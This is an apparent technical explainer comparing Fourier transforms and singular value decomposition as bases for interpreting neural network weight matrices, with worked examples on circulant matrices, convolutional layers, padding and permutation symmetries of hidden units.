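# Fourier transform or singular value decomposition: choosing a basis for inspecting neural network weights

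## Weight matrices, bases and the two decompositions

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, often inspect these matrices directly. They rarely learn much from the raw numbers, so they first rewrite the matrices in a different basis, a set of directions that can be combined to form any vector in a space. The bases discussed here are orthonormal, meaning their directions are perpendicular to one another and have length one.

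The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) and the singular value decomposition (SVD) are two ways of choosing a basis that recur in this work. The DFT expresses a list of numbers as a sum of cosine and sine waves along its index. The SVD expresses a matrix as a sum of terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, scales it and outputs the result along one output direction. The same matrix can look like noise in one basis and like a few clear components in the other.

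### What a weight matrix does

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Wx of m numbers. The simplest case is an outer product uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. It sends x to (v·x)u. The dot product v·x measures how much of the direction v the input contains, and the output is that amount of u, so v is called the read direction and u the write direction. Every matrix is a sum of such products. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a network's whole computation in these terms. Activations, the vectors that pass through the network on a particular input, represent information, and weights read that information, transform it and write the result. The paper also notes that one matrix generally has many such decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one matches the mechanisms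 a model uses on real inputs.

The most literal decomposition takes the matrix as it stands, entry by entry or neuron by neuron, where a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer after its nonlinear function. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model behaviour associated with both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports the same problem in attention heads, the transformer parts that move information between positions, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports it in whole layers.

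On some axes there is a more basic reason to distrust single coordinates. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. If someone applies a fixed rotation to the stream and compensates in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all the stream's coordinates change but the network still computes the same function, so no coordinate should mean anything in particular.

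Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this argument on a model with 200 million parameters and found that it held only partly. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They suspect that the cause is the Adam optimizer, which rescales weight updates coordinate by coordinate, but they did not show this conclusively. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the stream lost its heavy-tailed statistics and performance stayed essentially the same, so the network does not need those statistics to perform well.

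Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating the function's input changes the result (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The basis therefore can't be rotated freely, and individual neurons are more likely to have a meaning of their own, even if many have several.

### The matrices that recur

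The embedding matrix supplies the residual stream's starting vector. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the width of the stream. The unembedding matrix turns the stream's final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. Many models also have a table of position embeddings, with one row for each position in the sequence. The blocks between the embedding and unembedding are of two kinds. One is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which input weights map the stream to a layer of neurons and output weights write the neurons' activations back to the stream.

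An attention block consists of several heads. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows, so their products run from left to right. Each head has query, key and value matrices of size d × d_h and an output matrix of size d_h × d, with d_h much smaller than d. In their account these four matrices matter only through two products:

- The QK matrix is W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The score between positions i and j is xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_h, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. This determines where the head attends.
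- The OV matrix is W_OV = W_V W_O. The head adds xⱼ W_OV to the stream at position i, in proportion to the attention weight on j. This determines what it copies.

Both products are d × d but have rank at most d_h, which makes them natural candidates for the SVD. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small transformer with d = 128 and d_h = 32, where an SVD of either matrix has at most 32 terms. The language of reading and writing only partly fits the QK matrix. It produces a single score, so both of its sides read, one from the attending position and the other from the position attended to.

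Image networks also use the convolution kernel, a small grid of weights that slides across a picture. A kernel has four axes: height, width, input channels and output channels. A channel is one of a layer's feature maps, such as a map of where vertical edges occur. One must group the four axes into two before applying an ordinary SVD.

The most important factor in choosing a basis is whether an axis is ordered, that is, whether a shift in its index has a meaning. Pixel 6 lies one step to the right of pixel 5, for example, whereas channels 5 and 6 can be swapped, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes.

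| Weights | Ordered axes | Axes without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | tokens, in special cases such as integers modulo p | hidden coordinates |
| Position embedding | positions | hidden coordinates |
| QK and OV matrices | none | residual stream, on both sides |
| MLP input and output weights | none | residual stream; neurons |
| Convolution kernel | height, width | input and output channels |

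### The discrete Fourier transform

For a list of n numbers with n odd, the real DFT uses one constant vector, whose entries all equal 1/√n, and a pair of waves for every frequency k from 1 to (n−1)/2:

cₖ(j) = √(2/n) · cos(2πkj/n)  and  sₖ(j) = √(2/n) · sin(2πkj/n).

That makes n orthonormal vectors in all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes out this basis for odd prime n. An even n needs one more vector, which alternates between +1/√n and −1/√n. The frequency k is the number of full cycles a wave completes along the list.

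To transform a list, one takes its dot product with each cosine and sine vector. The cosine coefficient a and the sine coefficient b at one frequency together describe a single wave. Its magnitude is √(a² + b²), and the ratio of a to b gives its phase, the place where its crest falls. Starting the count at a different index changes a and b but not the magnitude, so plots of a spectrum usually show only the magnitude at each frequency.

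Many papers use complex numbers instead. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), for example, uses a transform matrix with entries e^(−2πirs/p)/√p. For real weights, the complex version carries the same information as the real one. Both preserve the sum of squares (Parseval's identity), so we can define the energy share of chosen components as the fraction of a matrix's summed squared entries that falls on them.

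### The singular value decomposition

The SVD writes any matrix as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where r is the rank. The scale factors sᵢ, the singular values, are positive and run from largest to smallest. The input directions vᵢ are orthonormal, and so are the output directions uᵢ. Together these are the singular vectors.

An online tutorial, *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, builds the decomposition one term at a time. The first input direction, v₁, is the unit vector that W stretches most. The length of Wv₁ is s₁, and its direction is u₁. The next, v₂, is the most stretched unit vector perpendicular to v₁, and the process continues until W sends every remaining perpendicular vector to zero. The output directions are also perpendicular, although the procedure only requires this of the input directions. If u₁ and u₂ were not perpendicular, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away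 from v₂ would produce a longer output, so v₁ would not be the unit vector that W stretches most.

The tutorial compares these terms with the neurons of an MLP, since a neuron also has a read direction and a write direction. But an SVD has at most as many terms as the stream has dimensions, while an MLP usually has more neurons than that, so the neurons' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A neuron also applies a nonlinear function between reading and writing, whereas an SVD is linear.

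Which singular vectors read from the input and which write to the output depends on the paper's convention. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, uses row vectors, so the left singular vectors uᵢ read and the right singular vectors vᵢ write. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several recent projects that interpret QK, OV and MLP weights through individual singular directions. The hope behind such work, as described in *Beyond Components* (2025), is that each term of the SVD could "in principle" support a distinct subfunction of a head or MLP.

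### One side or both

A change of basis can apply to either axis of a matrix or to both. An embedding table E for the integers modulo p, for example, has an ordered token axis and an unordered hidden axis. If the columns of F are the Fourier vectors, the one-sided transform FᵀE has one row per wave, and that row records how strongly each hidden coordinate follows the wave along the token axis. Because the hidden coordinates are arbitrary, it is sensible to summarize each row by its length, which stays the same when the hidden axis is rotated. Nanda and colleagues do this with their embedding matrix. A two-sided transform FᵀWG, where the columns of G are also Fourier vectors, suits a table W whose axes are both ordered. They use one on the logits, viewed as a function of the two numbers the network is adding.

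The SVD supplies a basis for each side of W. If the columns of U and V are the left and right singular vectors, UᵀWV is diagonal, with the singular values on the diagonal. A two-sided DFT rarely makes W diagonal. The main exception is when W is circulant, meaning that each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place with wrap-around. One can also use U alone, in which case the rows of UᵀE are perpendicular to each other and their lengths are the singular values.

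For the embedding table, the Fourier vectors and the left singular vectors each have one number per token. An observer can therefore use both, computing the singular vectors first and then taking the DFT of each to see whether it is a wave.

### Fixed in advance or taken from the weights

The DFT uses the same basis for every matrix of a given size, whatever its weights, and its result depends on the order of the index. The SVD computes its bases from the weights and depends only on lengths and angles. Shuffling the rows of a matrix shuffles the entries of its left singular vectors in the same way but leaves the singular values and right singular vectors unchanged.

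Suppose the integers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which run once around a circle. A Fourier transform along the token axis puts all the energy at frequency 1. Swapping the rows for 1 and 2 moves half the energy to frequency 2, but the set of points stays the same and both singular values remain √2.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found the same effect in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. With the embedding's rows in numerical order, the Fourier spectrum was almost flat. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfectly even energy and close to 1 for concentrated energy, was 0.07. Nguyen then sorted the rows by discrete logarithm, the exponent *k* for which 3^*k* equals the row's number modulo 113. Four frequencies now stood out, and the coefficient rose to 0.58. The SVD's components also looked noisy in numerical order, and several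 became recognisable waves only after the same sorting. The SVD can find the right directions whatever the row order, but a person may still need the right order to recognise them.

The SVD does not depend on the choice of orthonormal coordinates. This is an advantage on the residual stream, where the coordinates mean little, but a drawback on a neuron axis. The coordinates there are meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a singular vector usually mixes many neurons.

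### Best at every rank, and still hard to read

The strongest mathematical argument for the SVD is a theorem from psychometrics. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) addresses a problem in factor theory, the attempt to explain many measurements by a few underlying factors. The paper shows that the sum of the first k terms of the SVD is the closest approximation to W among all matrices of rank k or less, measured by summed squared error. That error equals the sum of the squared singular values left out.

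The same sum also minimizes the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. Any matrix B of rank k sends some unit vector in the span of v₁, …, vₖ₊₁ to zero, because that span has k + 1 dimensions. W − B acts on that vector as W does, and W stretches it by at least sₖ₊₁. Stopping the SVD after k terms achieves this lower bound, since the largest stretch its error can produce is exactly sₖ₊₁.

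Keeping k waves along one axis yields a matrix of rank at most k, so by the theorem it cannot approximate the original better than the first k terms of the SVD. However, comparing at equal rank somewhat favors the SVD, because its k terms include singular vectors that must be stored and interpreted, about k(m + n) numbers in all. The waves are known beforehand, so only their kn coefficients need to be stored. If an embedding really consists of waves, the Fourier description is shorter.

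A small approximation error also doesn't guarantee that the individual terms are meaningful. Suppose a matrix reads two perpendicular features with equal strength and writes them in directions 60 degrees apart. The two singular values are √1.5 and √0.5. The larger term reads the sum of the two features, and the smaller term reads their difference. Keeping only the larger term preserves 75% of the energy, the most any single term can, but doesn't isolate either feature. The SVD mixes the features because its output directions must be perpendicular, and the directions the network writes to are not.

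This is one reason Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, though they credit SVD studies with finding interpretable structure. They compare their own method to an SVD that allows more terms than the rank and selects them by their downstream effects.

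A compact decomposition is sometimes also easy to read. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) removed the nonlinear function that acts on single neurons, so that a symmetric matrix describes how pairs of inputs affect a chosen output. The eigenvectors of such a matrix serve as its singular vectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value give the best approximation at each rank. In a classifier of handwritten digits, these eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, but in models trained without added noise they concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Test accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.1% across all noise levels. The leading eigenvectors gave the best low-rank approximation in all of these models, but they were easy to read in only some.

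Anyone inspecting a weight matrix has to decide whether its axes have an order that suits a Fourier basis, or whether the directions must be computed from the matrix itself by singular value decomposition. They also have to decide what evidence would show that the choice was right.

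## How translation symmetry makes the Fourier basis the right one

For a square matrix, the DFT and the SVD are the same decomposition when shifting the input by one place, with wrap-around, always shifts the output by one place. The Fourier waves are then singular vectors of the matrix. Convolutional layers come close to meeting this condition, because they apply the same weights at every position in an image.

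### Matrices that commute with shifts

Let a vector x have entries x₀ to xₙ₋₁, arranged on a ring so that x₀ follows xₙ₋₁. The cyclic shift S moves every entry one place forward, so (Sx)ⱼ = xⱼ₋₁, with indices taken modulo n. A matrix M commutes with S if SM = MS, which means that shifting a vector and then applying M gives the same result as applying M and then shifting.

Only circulant matrices commute with S. Bamieh (2018) proves this in *Discovering Transforms* by comparing the entries of SM and MS. Multiplying M by S on the left moves every row down one place, so the entry of SM in row i and column j is M(i−1, j). Multiplying on the right moves every column one place to the left, so the same entry of MS is M(i, j+1). If the two products are equal, each entry of M equals the one diagonally below it to the right. Following the diagonal back to column 0 gives M(i, j) = M(i−j, 0), so each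 entry depends only on i − j and M is circulant. The steps also work in reverse, so every circulant matrix commutes with S.

A circulant matrix has only n free numbers, the entries a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ of its first column, and

M = a₀I + a₁S + a₂S² + … + aₙ₋₁Sⁿ⁻¹.

Circulant matrices are polynomials in the shift S (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025), so how S acts on a vector determines how every circulant matrix acts on it.

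### From eigenvectors to singular vectors

An eigenvector of S is a non-zero vector w that S multiplies by a number μ. The equation Sw = μw means that wⱼ₋₁ = μwⱼ, so each step around the ring divides the entry by μ. Since n steps lead back to the starting entry, μⁿ must equal 1. Exactly n complex numbers satisfy this, μₖ = e^(−2πik/n) for k from 0 to n − 1. The eigenvector for μₖ has entries e^(2πikj/n), which form a cosine wave of frequency k plus i times a sine wave of the same frequency.

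Now take any matrix M that commutes with S. For the wave w of frequency k,

S(Mw) = M(Sw) = μₖ(Mw).

So Mw, unless it is zero, is also an eigenvector of S with the value μₖ. The n values are all different, so each belongs to one wave only, up to scaling. Mw must therefore be a multiple of w, and w is an eigenvector of M too. To find the multiple, apply the polynomial in S to w:

λₖ = a₀ + a₁e^(−2πik/n) + a₂e^(−4πik/n) + … + aₙ₋₁e^(−2πik(n−1)/n).

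This is the DFT of the first column, without the factor 1/√n that makes the transform preserve lengths.

The eigenvalues λₖ can be negative or complex, but singular values cannot. If we write λₖ as |λₖ|e^(iθₖ), M scales the wave by |λₖ| and shifts its phase by θₖ. We can include the phase shift in the output direction, so that the input direction is the wave, the output direction is the phase-shifted wave, and the singular value is |λₖ|. Both sets of directions are orthonormal, so this is an SVD. In real numbers, M turns a cosine wave into a cosine wave of the same frequency, |λₖ| times as tall and with its crests moved. The SVD has the same terms as the DFT but orders them by size instead of frequency.

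The argument depends on the waves being perpendicular. For matrices without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, the magnitudes of the eigenvalues can differ greatly from the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has only the eigenvalue 0, but it has a singular value of 1.

Bamieh stresses that one change of basis makes every circulant matrix diagonal at once. This matters when several such matrices act in sequence. If A and B are both circulant, BA multiplies the wave of frequency k by the product of their two coefficients, and one can follow each frequency through both matrices separately. Separate SVDs of A and B offer no such guarantee, since the output directions computed for A need not match the input directions computed for B. (For groups whose operations do not commute, a shared basis can only reduce the matrices to small blocks.)

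### A four-by-four example

Let C be the circulant matrix with first row (2, 1, 0, 1):

```
2 1 0 1
1 2 1 0
0 1 2 1
1 0 1 2
```

The matrix C replaces each entry on a ring of four with twice itself plus its two neighbours. If S shifts entries one place forwards, then S³ shifts them one place backwards, and C is the polynomial 2I + S + S³ in S. Its eigenvalues are therefore λₖ = 2 + 2cos(πk/2), which gives 4, 2, 0 and 2 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

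| Frequency | Real waves | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Direct multiplication confirms the table. For example, C turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (2, 0, −2, 0). The squared singular values and the squared entries of C each add up to 24, and the constant wave's energy share is two thirds.

The repeated value 2 allows other choices of singular vectors. C also turns (1, 1, −1, −1) into (2, 2, −2, −2) and (1, −1, −1, 1) into (2, −2, −2, 2). These two vectors are also perpendicular, so after scaling to length one they are equally valid singular vectors. They are the first pair rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane, and they are still waves of frequency 1, though the crest of (1, 1, −1, −1) falls halfway between entries 0 and 1.

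This repetition follows from the symmetry. Shifting the cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) by one place gives its partner, the sine (0, 1, 0, −1). A shift leaves a vector's length unchanged, and C commutes with shifts, so C must stretch both vectors by the same factor. On a longer ring, one shift turns a cosine into a mixture of cosine and sine, and the same reasoning applies to the whole plane they span. The constant wave has no partner, because shifting leaves it unchanged. The alternating wave, which exists only for even n, has no partner either, because shifting only reverses its sign.

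The pairs also appear in complex notation. For real weights, the Fourier coefficient at frequency n − k is the complex conjugate of the one at k, so the two have the same magnitude. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) uses this to save memory in layers designed to be circulant, storing only the first ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 coefficients, which determine the rest. The largest magnitude among the stored coefficients is the layer's largest singular value, so finding it doesn't require a separate SVD.

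### Equal and nearly equal singular values

The same freedom exists in any matrix with a repeated singular value. If two terms share the value s, they contribute s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating v₁ and v₂ by any angle within their plane, and u₁ and u₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged. The matrix therefore determines the two planes but not the vectors within them. The vectors an SVD routine returns depend on the details of its arithmetic.

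When equal singular values belong to the cosine and sine of a single frequency k, an SVD routine may return any mixture of the two. This does little harm, because the mixture is another wave of frequency k and only its phase is arbitrary. The problem is worse when different frequencies happen to have the same magnitude, because the routine may then return mixtures of waves with different frequencies. The shift S is the extreme case because all its eigenvalues have magnitude 1. Its singular values therefore all equal 1, and any orthonormal basis can serve as its input directions. A routine could return the standard basis vectors, even though the waves are the natural description of a shift.

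Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties have almost the same effect. *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (Vu, 2010) illustrates this with a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Its singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a small matrix with rows (−ε, ε) and (ε, ε) produces the rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but however small ε is, the singular vectors turn by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

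Similar noise can select the rotated pair in C. Let z = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and add 0.01·zzᵀ, which changes each entry by 0.0025. The singular values become 4, 2.01, 2 and 0. This breaks the tie, so a sufficiently precise routine must return (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) instead of the vectors in the table. Someone who saw only these vectors might look for a reason why the network uses that phase, but the cause is a change of about 0.1% in the largest entries.

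The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the gap between singular values. A theorem by Wedin, which Vu quotes for the first singular vector, bounds the sine of the angle between the original and noisy vectors by a constant times ‖E‖/δ. Here ‖E‖ is the most that the noise matrix E can stretch any unit vector, and δ is the gap between the first and second singular values. In Vu's example, ‖E‖ is √2·ε and δ is 2ε, so for every ε the ratio is about 0.71, the sine of 45 degrees.

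Whole subspaces are more stable than individual singular vectors. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version of Wedin's theorem for the span of the first r singular vectors. If the gap g between singular values r and r + 1 exceeds ‖E‖, the span moves by at most √2·‖E‖/(g − ‖E‖), which also bounds the sine of the largest angle between the old and new spans. For C, noise with ‖E‖ = 0.1 turns the constant direction by at most about 4 degrees. The same limit holds for the three-dimensional span of all the non-zero terms. The plane of frequency-1 waves is the part of that span perpendicular to the constant direction, so it also barely moves. Within the plane, the same noise can turn the singular vectors by any angle.

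These bounds hold for even the worst possible noise, and Vu proves that random noise often changes the singular vectors less. Suppose a matrix has low rank r and a large leading singular value, and the noise added to it has independent entries of +1 or −1. The general bound requires a gap of order √n to keep the first singular vector close to its original direction, while Vu's requires one of order √(r log n). The differences that training leaves may not behave like independent random entries, so the worst-case bound is safer to use for weights.

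An observer should check the gaps between singular values before interpreting any single singular vector. Where several values nearly coincide, the observer should interpret the span of their singular vectors as a whole. To test whether the span contains a wave, one can project the wave onto it and measure how much of the wave's length remains. The result does not depend on which vectors the routine returned for that span.

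### Convolutional layers with many channels

The matrix C is a small convolution, since it slides the kernel (1, 2, 1) around a ring. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended the result from rings to image layers. They wanted the singular values because these limit how much a layer can amplify signals going forward and gradients going back. Their theorem covers layers that wrap around at the image edges and move the kernel one pixel at a time.

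With one input channel and one output channel, an n × n image is a list of n² numbers and the layer is an n² × n² matrix. This matrix commutes with horizontal and vertical shifts, so its eigenvectors are two-dimensional waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Its singular values are the magnitudes of the two-dimensional DFT of the kernel, after padding the kernel with zeros to the size of the image.

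With m input channels and m output channels, the full matrix has m²n⁴ entries. It consists of m² blocks, one for each pair of an input channel and an output channel, and each block is a one-channel convolution of the kind just described. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. The two-dimensional DFT makes every block diagonal at once, because all the blocks have the same eigenvectors.
2. A wave of frequency (u, v) can therefore only produce a wave of frequency (u, v), though it may pass from one channel to another. Sorting the rows and columns by frequency splits the full matrix into n² separate m × m matrices.
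3. The matrix P for frequency (u, v) contains, in row c and column d, the Fourier coefficient at (u, v) of the kernel that leads from input channel d to output channel c.
4. The singular values of the layer are those of all n² matrices P together.

Translation symmetry determines the basis over space, but channels have no order and no shift symmetry, so an SVD is needed to find the directions among them. The same procedure also gives the singular vectors, each of which van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, build by multiplying a Fourier wave over the image by a singular vector over the channels.

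A small example shows why each frequency needs its own SVD. A layer on a ring of four positions has two input channels and one output channel. It applies the blurring kernel (1, 2, 1) to the first channel and the edge-detecting kernel (−1, 2, −1) to the second, then adds the results. At frequencies 0, 1 and 2, the two channels have the coefficients (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). The output therefore depends only on the first channel at frequency 0, equally on both at frequency 1 and only on the second at frequency 2, so no single direction in channel space describes the layer at every frequency. The layer's singular values are 4, 2√2, 2√2 and 4, with frequency 1 counted twice for its cosine and sine.

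Frequencies 0 and 2 are tied at 4 in this example, so an ordinary SVD of the whole 4 × 8 matrix may mix them. It could return an input direction that combines a constant in the first channel with an alternating pattern in the second. The matching output direction would be (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2, which is nonzero at every other position. This SVD is correct but obscures the simple description. Working frequency by frequency avoids this because the DFT has already separated the waves.

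Sedghi and colleagues' algorithm takes two lines of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. With slightly different variable names, it is:

```
P = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(0, 1))
s = np.linalg.svd(P, compute_uv=False)
```

The first line pads the kernel and transforms its two spatial axes. The second computes a separate SVD over the two channel axes at every frequency. Sedghi and colleagues checked the output against singular values computed from the full matrix. They also point out that, barring rare coincidences, only about half of the mn² values are distinct, because of the same pairing of cosines and sines.

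An SVD of the full matrix takes on the order of n⁶m³ operations. The two-line Fourier method needs m² Fourier transforms and n² small SVDs, which take on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations in total. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for the full SVD and 3 × 10⁸ for the Fourier method. In tests with 16 channels, van Betteray and colleagues needed more than 400 seconds for the full matrix of a 32 × 32 input and ran out of memory beyond 64 × 64. The Fourier method computed the more than one million singular values for a 256 × 256 input in 2.5 seconds.

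Their own method removes the log n term. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine positions, so one can add up nine terms directly at each frequency instead of running a fast Fourier transform over a grid that is mostly zeros. At an input size of 16,384 × 16,384, their method took 125 minutes instead of 181. About 50 of the 56 minutes saved came from the order in which their code left the numbers in memory, which made the subsequent SVDs faster.

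An SVD of the kernel's own weights gives different singular values from an SVD of the whole layer. Sedghi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier shortcut by Yoshida and Miyato, who flattened the k × k × m × m kernel into a matrix with k²m rows and m columns. That matrix has only m singular values, and the largest is often far from the layer's true maximum. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the flattened matrix is a single column with singular value √6, about 2.45, whereas C stretches the constant vector by 4. The flattened matrix describes how the layer responds to one patch of the image and leaves out the overlap between neighbouring patches, which lets a broad, even input produce a larger response.

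### Zero padding and image borders

Most image networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so a pixel at the left edge has no neighbour at the right edge. The resulting matrix is Toeplitz, meaning its entries still depend only on i − j, but without wrap-around. It no longer commutes with the cyclic shift, so the proof above does not apply.

Zero padding replaces the two corner 1s in C with 0s. The singular values change from 4, 2, 2 and 0 to 2 + 2cos(πj/5) for j = 1 to 4, or roughly 3.62, 2.62, 1.38 and 0.38, so no two are equal any more. The singular vectors are now sine waves that would reach zero just outside each end of the list, like the vibrations of a string fixed at both ends. The borders now fix their phase.

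On larger images the border has less effect on the singular values, because a smaller fraction of the pixels lie near it. Yi (2020) proved in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* that the average difference between the wrapped and padded singular values shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For layers with 16 channels, van Betteray and colleagues found clear differences between the two on 4 × 4 inputs and close agreement on 32 × 32 inputs.

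Yi also proposed correcting the singular values from the wrapped calculation by sorting them, drawing a smooth curve through them and reading new values off the curve at slightly shifted points. In tests on 10 × 10 inputs with kernels from two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-20, this brought the values moderately closer to the exact ones with almost no extra computation.

The largest singular value needs separate treatment because it is hard to infer from an average. A padded layer is equivalent to placing the image in an endless field of zeros, convolving the whole field and cropping the result. Neither placing nor cropping can make a vector longer, so the padded layer cannot stretch any input by more than the kernel's strongest response at any frequency, as Yi also proves. However, the DFT samples only n frequencies along each axis, and the peak may fall between them. For example,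 the kernel (−1, 0, 1) on six positions has a largest singular value of about 1.73 with wrap-around and about 1.80 with zero padding.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, derived a safety factor for such cases. They start from an upper estimate of the wrapped layer's largest singular value, which they sharpen by repeatedly multiplying each frequency's matrix by its own conjugate transpose. They then multiply the estimate by

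(1 / (1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋/n,

where k is the kernel's width and t counts the stages of sharpening. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 224 × 224 image, the factor adds only about 0.5% even at t = 6. On a 32 × 32 image the theorem permits no more than t = 4, and the factor adds about 4%. Anyone who needs a guaranteed limit can thus keep the convenient Fourier calculation and pay a small premium for the borders.

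The singular vectors do not converge in the same way. For the padded kernel (1, 2, 1), the leading singular vector is a single arch, high in the middle and low at both ends, whereas for the wrapped version it is constant. On a line of 32 positions, the leading singular values are nearly equal, at 3.99 for the padded version and 4 for the wrapped one. Yet the constant vector accounts for only 83% of the arch's energy, and this share falls towards 81% as the line grows. The gaps between neighbouring singular values shrink faster than the disturbance at the border, so the border still determines which mixture of low frequencies forms the leading singular vector. The DFT therefore describes well how strongly a padded layer responds at each frequency, but a singular vector computed from the full matrix can spread over several frequencies even though the same kernel acts at every position.

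## Axes without an order, and how to test for structure

The order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so shifting them by one place only renumbers them, whereas shifting an image by one pixel moves the picture. A Fourier transform along the hidden axis still produces a spectrum, so an observer needs a way to tell real structure from an effect of the numbering.

### Renumbering hidden units

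Take a layer that computes W₂σ(W₁x + b), where the nonlinear function σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b with Pb and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the layer's output unchanged, because reordering the inputs to σ reorders its outputs in the same way, and Pᵀ then undoes the reordering. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a simpler explanation: the layer's output is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

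A layer with d hidden units has d! equivalent numberings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ for 80 units. Each numbering can give a different Fourier spectrum along the hidden axis, and training from a random starting point doesn't systematically favor any of them. Reordering the rows of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so they are the same for every numbering.

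Singular values do depend on another arbitrary choice, the scale of each unit, in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. If two units have perpendicular input weights of length one, the singular values of W₁ are 1 and 1. Doubling one unit's input weights changes them to 2 and 1. Sigmoid and tanh units don't allow this rescaling. Tanh units do allow sign flips, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, but those don't change the singular values. With ReLU units, an observer should fix the scale before computing an SVD, for example by giving every unit's input weights length one and adjusting its bias and output weights to match.

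The 4 × 4 circulant matrix C from the previous section shows how much damage a small renumbering can do. Swapping its second and third output rows gives

```
2 1 0 1
0 1 2 1
1 2 1 0
1 0 1 2
```

The singular values are still 4, 2, 2 and 0. With complex Fourier waves on both sides, C was diagonal, so the diagonal held 100% of its energy. After the reordering, the diagonal entries are 4, 1, 0 and 1, which hold 18 of the 24 units of energy, or 75%. The constant component accounts for 16 of those 18 units, and it doesn't change under any reordering because it depends only on the average of all the entries. If we exclude it, the diagonal's share falls from 100% to 25%.

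The swapped matrix also appears to turn slow waves into fast ones. If the input is a wave of frequency 1, half of the output's energy is in the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). This would be a real property of the layer if the rows were pixels, but if they are hidden units, it results only from the order in which they were numbered.

### Name what each axis indexes

The easiest test is to write down what neighbouring indices on each axis stand for, and which changes to the axis would leave the network's function unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) worked out most of these changes for transformers in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The table adds what they imply for the choice of basis.

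| Axis | Changes that leave the function the same | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | reordering; also rescaling with ReLU | a DFT measures the numbering |
| Attention heads | reordering | a DFT across heads measures the numbering |
| Coordinates inside a head | any invertible map | use the QK and OV products, not the separate matrices |
| Residual stream | any rotation, once the normalization layers are rewritten | a DFT measures the coordinates; singular values stay the same |
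| Pixels, positions, integers modulo p | none in general | a DFT may fit |

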